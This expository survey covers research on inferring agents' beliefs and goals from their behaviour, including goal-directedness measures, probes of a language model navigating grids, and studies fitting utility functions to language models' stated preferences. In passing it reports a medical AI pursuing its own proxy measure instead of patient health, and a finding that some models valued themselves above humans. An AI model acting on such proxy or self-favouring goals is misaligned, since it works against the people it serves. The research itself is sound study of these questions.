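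An observer who asks what the agent believes has two possible answers. If the agent's goal is still to succeed from here on, it must be certain that it is in Y, since it would choose a if it thought X nine times as likely. In this way of updating, which McGregor and colleagues call *value-laden filtering*, the observer applies Bayes' rule to what the agent has sensed and also assumes that the agent has not yet succeeded. The observer can instead redefine the goal so that only the first success counts. The agent then holds the ordinary Bayesian belief that it is probably in X, and chooses b because nothing it does in X matters. McGregor and colleagues prove that both answers are always available for an agent that is optimal among all possible policies. The observer cannot tell from the second action whether the agent has an odd belief or a goal that it may already have met.

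The rule can fail for agents with limited abilities. McGregor and colleagues model a limitation as a restricted set of policies, and call an agent optimal if its policy does as well as any other in the set. Value-laden filtering still works if the set is closed under *splicing*, which means that for any two policies in the set, the set also contains the policy that follows the first until a particular history occurs and then switches to the second.

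A limit on memory can violate this condition. Their counterexample is a version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory. Suppose a driver has to take the second exit to get home, but the two exits look the same and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. He never gets home if he always takes the exit or always drives on. If he leaves with probability x at each exit, he gets home with probability (1 − x) × x, which is highest at x = 0.5, where it equals 25%. Given that he has passed the first exit, he should certainly take the next one, but he still takes it only half the time. The spliced policy, "drive past once, then leave", is not in the set because it needs memory. An observer who ignored the driver's poor memory might conclude that he only weakly prefers to get home.

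### Can behaviour mark out an agent?

Without such limits, every system is optimal for some teleo-environment, if only a trivial one in which nothing it does affects its success. McGregor and colleagues therefore ask which policies are *uniquely* optimal for some teleo-environment, and prove that these are exactly the deterministic ones. A random policy cannot be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, so is each of them. A deterministic policy is uniquely optimal if the observer attributes to the system the belief that a single departure from it would make success impossible. For example, Dennett's lectern, which stays where it is, is optimal for a world in which any movement would rule out success.

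So a system that is not an agent can produce any deterministic behaviour that an agent can. McGregor and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone can tell the two apart, even in principle, and they present this result as a challenge to using Bayes' rule to compare agents and devices. The challenge is weaker if the observer gives long and contrived attributions a low prior probability, as that method allows.

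McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can identify which attributions are consistent but not which are useful, although Dennett's account depends on usefulness. They suspect that the answer lies in the limits of real agents, whose delays and mistakes carry information about how they think. Their framework also cannot distinguish between believing that a jar contains seven biscuits and believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, though a person might well hold only one of these beliefs.

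### Predicting an agent whose beliefs are partly unknown

An observer who can't determine an agent's beliefs may still be able to limit what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out these limits for an agent in a new environment. They make three main assumptions:

- The agent acts as though it had a causal model of the world, and it maximises expected utility according to that model.
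- The agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision in the original environment are correct.
- The observer can see the utility that the agent receives, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the results of every decision in the original environment.

The second and third assumptions prevent the exchange between belief and utility. The agent's beliefs about causes that were never tested in the original environment remain unknown.

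Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure is at level 1 in 40% of patients and level 0 in the rest, whichever treatment they receive. The AI's utility is 1 if the patient ends up healthy and 0 otherwise.

| Treatment | Healthy at level 1 | Healthy at level 0 | Healthy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3 | 40% |
| 1 | all | 1 in 3 | 60% |

The AI prefers treatment 1 for these patients. It then has to treat people who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at level 1. Everyone at level 1 recovered with treatment 1, which suggests it is still the better choice, but patients who were naturally at that level may have differed from the others in fitness or habits, so the drug may not make the others respond as they did. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that agree with every figure in the table. In one, treatment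 1 cures 80% of the patients on the drug and treatment 0 cures 20%. In the other, treatment 1 cures 40% and treatment 0 cures 80%. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so can't predict its choice.

The limits come from assuming that either none or all of the untested patients recover. With treatment 1, the 40% who were already at level 1 recover, and the AI may believe anything about the other 60%, so its expected success rate is between 40% and 100%. With treatment 0, half of the 40% recover, and the same uncertainty about the other 60% gives a range of 20% to 80%. The AI may therefore believe that treatment 1 is anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0 to 80 points better.

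The observer can rule out a decision only if its best case is worse than some other decision's worst case. If z is the new setting and nothing else about the patient is known, decision d* is ruled out exactly when some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z, healthy) > P_d*(z, healthy) + 1 − P_d*(z)

where each P is a share of all patients in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues prove that if no d meets this condition, some causal model consistent with the record makes d* the best choice or ties it with the best. With the recovery rates in the example, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two-thirds of the original patients had been at level 1. An agent is thus easier to predict when the new situation was already common in the old environment.

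Records from further environments narrow the range of beliefs the AI could hold. But if the AI learns only that blood pressure now works differently in some unspecified way, it could believe that either treatment is better by as much as the full 1, whatever it did before. Some information about the new patients can help. If the observer and the AI both know that 90% of an older population is at level 1, then the AI can believe treatment 1 is worse for patients at that level by at most about 0.56, which still doesn't rule out either treatment.

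The same data limit how much harm the AI can believe it does. Suppose that treatment 1 harms a patient if it leaves them ill when treatment 0 would have left them healthy. In the original environment, 40% of patients would be healthy with treatment 0 and 40% are ill with treatment 1. These could be the same people or different people, so the AI may believe that it harms anywhere from none to 40% of its patients. Its beliefs about fairness are harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues ask how well the AI thinks members of one group would have done if they had belonged to another, and prove that its behaviour is compatible with any answer from 0 to 100%.

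Real agents will not meet the assumptions exactly. If the AI's beliefs about the original environment may misplace up to 0.1 of the probability for each treatment, treatment 1 could be worse by as much as 0.6 instead of 0.4. Bellot and colleagues estimated 0.55 by random sampling. If the AI ignores small differences in expected utility, the observer can rule out a decision only when the difference is large enough for the AI to act on.

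The AI may also have learned to pursue something other than the patient's health, such as its own measure of the disease's progress. Suppose the observer knows only that when a patient is healthy, the AI's measure also counts them as healthy at least 90% of the time. Treatment 1 could then be worse by as much as 0.64 in the AI's view, and treatment 0 by as much as 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's measure relates to the patient's health, both figures rise to 1, so the AI's past behaviour doesn't rule out any possibility.

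## Measuring goals in trained AI systems

The medical AI in the last example was imaginary, but researchers have also tried to measure goals in real systems. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network does well on the training tasks. This process doesn't produce a reward function that anyone can look up, so even the developers have to infer what the finished system is trying to achieve.

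### How much a goal improves prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict it. Its measure, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we predict the system's behaviour by assuming a goal than by guessing.

Since an agent can pursue a goal badly, they need a model of pursuit at every level of skill. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. In an MDP, these policies follow the familiar exponential rule, with values that allow for the agent's own later randomness, and differ only in β. MEG uses the β that predicts best:

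MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ln π_β(a|s) − ln(1/k)]

Here k is the number of available actions, and the average is over the agent's actual behaviour. If the agent makes several decisions, we sum their terms.

In one example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. With the best β, the model predicts that the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

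To find the best β, a computer compares the utility the agent collects with what the model policy would collect. It raises β if the agent collects more and lowers it if the agent collects less. The units of utility make no difference, because β adjusts to them.

The best β can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but they keep the simpler version, so the score alone doesn't show whether the mouse wants the cheese or avoids it.

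### Which utilities to allow

If the utility function is unknown, the observer can search a class of utility functions, such as all functions of the agent's location, and take the highest MEG in that class. The choice of class can change the answer completely, as it does in the two-room example. The table gives scores in bits per decision for an agent that is in each room equally often.

| Behaviour | Utility depends only on the room | Utility may also depend on the action |
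|---|---|---|
| Goes to B and stays | 1 | 1 |
| Takes the better action 73% of the time | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Walks back and forth for ever | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |

The agent that walks back and forth leaves whichever room it is in, so attributing a preference between the rooms to it doesn't help to predict its behaviour. A reward for moving predicts it perfectly. But if utility can depend on actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the allowed utility functions include one that rewards doing exactly what the agent did. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the system's own actions out of the utility function. For the same reason, they think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. However, leaving out a variable that the agent cares about can make the score misleadingly low.

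They tested MEG in Cliff World, a 4 by 10 grid where an agent walks from the top left corner to the top right. The goal is worth 10, the cliff squares along the top row are worth −10 and every other square is worth −1. Wind carries the agent one square further up than its move would have taken it 30% of the time. For the version of MEG with unknown utility, a small neural network represented the possible utilities of the squares.

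Both versions of the score fell as the best policy acted at random more often, from 10% to 90% of the time. The researchers then widened the goal from one square to as many as four, and used the best policy each time. The score for the true reward fell, because many policies do well at an easy task and success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The score with unknown utility stayed high, because the search found a utility that rewards only the nearest goal squares. The best policy heads for those squares, so this narrower goal predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does.

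MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect a target only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the target. An agent working towards an outcome next week must therefore appear goal-directed about tomorrow's state. This lets an observer detect the goal-directedness early, but the score doesn't show whether the agent wants tomorrow's state for its own sake.

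MEG compares a goal with guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues compared goals with mechanisms. The two-entry table that leads to B therefore gets the full score of 1 bit. The score also depends on where the agent spends its time, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads them to different parts of the environment.

### Lack of ability or lack of a goal

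A low score may mean that an agent isn't pursuing the goal or that it can't reach it. A common measure for navigation agents has this problem. As Lassiter and Bent (2026) describe it in *Defining AI Agents*, a successful attempt scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, a failure scores zero, and the scores are averaged over many attempts. An agent that takes 20 steps to reach a target 10 steps away scores 0.5 for that attempt, whether it was lost or wasn't trying.

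In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by looking inside the model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square on a grid shown to it in full as text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. Every move was optimal on the open floors, but only 67% were in the densest mazes.

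They then reflected the grids, rotated them, transposed them, or swapped the start and the goal. An agent that had only learned to move down and right would do worse on many of the changed grids. The model did about as well as before, with no statistically significant difference on any measure.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two paths to the goal were equally short and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. An observer who fitted a reward to these routes might conclude that the model values keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt didn't fully suppress this association.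 If so, the behaviour would be a habit from other tasks, like the defaults that made an agent's values hard to infer.

To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues used *probes*, small classifiers that learn to read information from a network's internal activity. The better probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares. It often misplaced the goal, but by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map the probe decoded and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They take this as evidence that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

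The 58% figure weights easy and hard grids equally. If each wall density is weighted by the model's error rate, the decoded map accounts for roughly half of the errors. In the densest mazes, it accounts for only 37%. Some of this agreement would arise by chance. On an open floor, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so a map with the goal slightly out of place would match some random mistakes.

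The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did (about 87% versus 82.5%), so the probe must have missed some of the information the model had. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal raised the decoded map's accuracy above the real grid's, but it also made the test easier, because a move then counts as correct if it is right for any one of those positions.

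A model does not always use the information that a probe can read from it. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choice of move changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They regard the causal link between the map and the behaviour as unproven. They had also told the model its goal, so the study tested how well it pursued a known goal, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

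### Utilities fitted to stated choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had written into a prompt. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They drew the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes and presented each pair in both orders.

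They fitted the choices with a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it does so 69% of the time.

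As one test of coherence, Mazeika and colleagues measured how often a model's preferences go in a circle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three options. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Larger models were also more decisive, and a utility function described their choices better. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge as models grow, and reported that some models valued themselves above humans.

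If a model always picks the option it sees first, averaging over the two orders gives each option 50%, which the fit treats as indifference. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) points out that Mazeika and colleagues treat any remaining inconsistency as random variation, and argues that a model's preferences change with the deployment context.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) present a more direct challenge in *Incoherent Values?* They argue that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a clean river to a new library should also prefer an even cleaner river to the library. The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After checks by people and another language model, they kept 100 of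 these sets and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

Every model did better when given time to reason, but the largest was less coherent than the medium-sized one. This is evidence against the claim that coherence grows with scale, at least within this model family.

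The test is strict because one small dip in six steps is enough to fail. If dips were independent, a pass rate of 74% would mean that about one step in 20 went the wrong way, and 25% would mean about one in five, so these models are far from choosing at random. But a model that rejects all seven versions of an outcome also passes, so a pass does not always show that the model distinguished between them.

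Later work in 2026 also found that a single utility function was too simple. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had language models estimate what people would pay for things. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that $10 would compensate them for swapping the lamp for the clock. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. These judgements were about other people's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence of the models' own preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compares models' choices on subjects from jokes to moral dilemmas, and reports that several hidden rankings predict the choices better than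 a single ranking.

An observer's model of error also affects how much inconsistency they find. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences from economic choice tasks. It uses a Boltzmann rule that allows for *lapses*, in which the language model picks an option at random whatever the stakes. With a plain Boltzmann rule, an observer would have to explain a lapse on an important question by a lower β or a smaller difference in value. The study also checks whether the estimated preferences agree with those inferred from how the language models play strategic games.

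### Do the preferences motivate anything?

Even a perfectly coherent ranking might not affect what a model does outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven language models. They first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had, and these predicted 94% of held-out choices. Then they asked each model to write competition entries, which included essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in that model's own ranking. A panel of other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

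| Contrast | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51% |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 77% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 41% |

The 51% is indistinguishable from chance. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse in response to the prompt, and that the judges could notice. The models may not have believed the sponsor's promise, which would explain the first row. But they did worse work for a harmful cause, so they didn't ignore the promised outcomes altogether. That effect may reflect training, since Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

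A person may also sincerely rank one charity above another but work equally hard for both, out of habit or professional pride, so the result doesn't prove that the rankings are meaningless. It does show that a utility function can predict one kind of behaviour very well and be useless for predicting another.

### From past behaviour to new situations

Rohin Shah, who led the earlier study on learning an agent's biases, raised a similar problem in response to the view that being an agent just means having behaviour that the intentional stance reliably predicts. He noted that arguments that AI could cause human extinction depend on a system doing something new after deployment. All the evidence that the stance predicts the system, however, comes from situations that did not lead to extinction. Shah thought an observer would need another kind of evidence, such as knowledge of the system's mechanism,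 trends across AI systems or the kinds of solution that training favours, to expect the same goal to predict the system's behaviour in a situation that could lead to extinction.

One commenter replied that the observer could also require the goal to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. To build a model that does this, the observer would want to match the real causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, and so would need assumptions about how the system works. The commenter agreed with Shah that the stance alone can't support the argument for AI risk, but saw these assumptions as an addition to the stance. The commenter also thought that starting from the stance made clear what else the argument needs.

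The two largely agree, since both accept that the stance explains what people mean by an agent and that accounting for past behaviour is not enough. The commenter's stricter requirement is reasonable, but an observer can check it only in situations already tried. Zhou and Ackerman tested one such situation, and the fitted utilities failed there. A goal that passed would still be uncertain in situations less like the tests. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that changing a system's circumstances may help distinguish true goals from those that fit only one setting, but they leave this to future work.

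### Is there anything objective to measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They hold that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are less damaging to MEG than they suggest. Suppose there is no cheese in the grid, or a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Every policy is then optimal, so they object that random wandering can't be distinguished from pursuing the goal. But if all actions have the same utility, the model predicts them with equal probability at every β, and MEG is zero for all behaviour. That seems right for a measure of evidence, because nothing the mouse does could show what it wants.

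They also ask how anyone could tell whether a mouse wants cheese, this particular cheese, or just relief from hunger. A record of its behaviour in one grid can't settle this, but an experimenter could replace the cheese with a different kind, or feed the mouse beforehand. Each experiment would rule out some descriptions, but finer distinctions can always be drawn, so some ambiguity would always remain.

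Adding a second mouse makes goals harder to measure in practice, because each mouse may be reasoning about the other. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard show that exact models of such reasoning quickly become too large to compute. This limits what an observer can measure, but they acknowledge that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

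Their criticism also applies to probes, because different systems may pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. However, the weights determine everything a network does, so running a network on examples of both tasks would probably reveal which one it had learned. The experiment therefore shows only that these probes failed to find the information. Arghal and colleagues had an easier job because they read the activity of a single model while it worked on a known task.

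A harder objection to probes is that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse may have learned to look for something yellow, which in its surroundings is always cheese. Someone who could read its brain perfectly would find only "yellow", and would also need to know its surroundings to say that it was looking for cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument is strongest on the choices an observer makes before measuring anything. The agent that walks back and forth scored 0 with one class of utilities and 1 with another, and its behaviour doesn't determine which class to use. But two observers who agree on the class and the environment will calculate the same score. The measure is therefore objective in a limited sense, close to Dennett's view that observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance but not whether it works.

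Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions. For safety testing, they would prefer to put AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watch what happens, without first deciding what goals the systems have. This avoids having to choose a utility class, but a simulation has to resemble the situations the systems will later face, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the ways people use AI keep changing.
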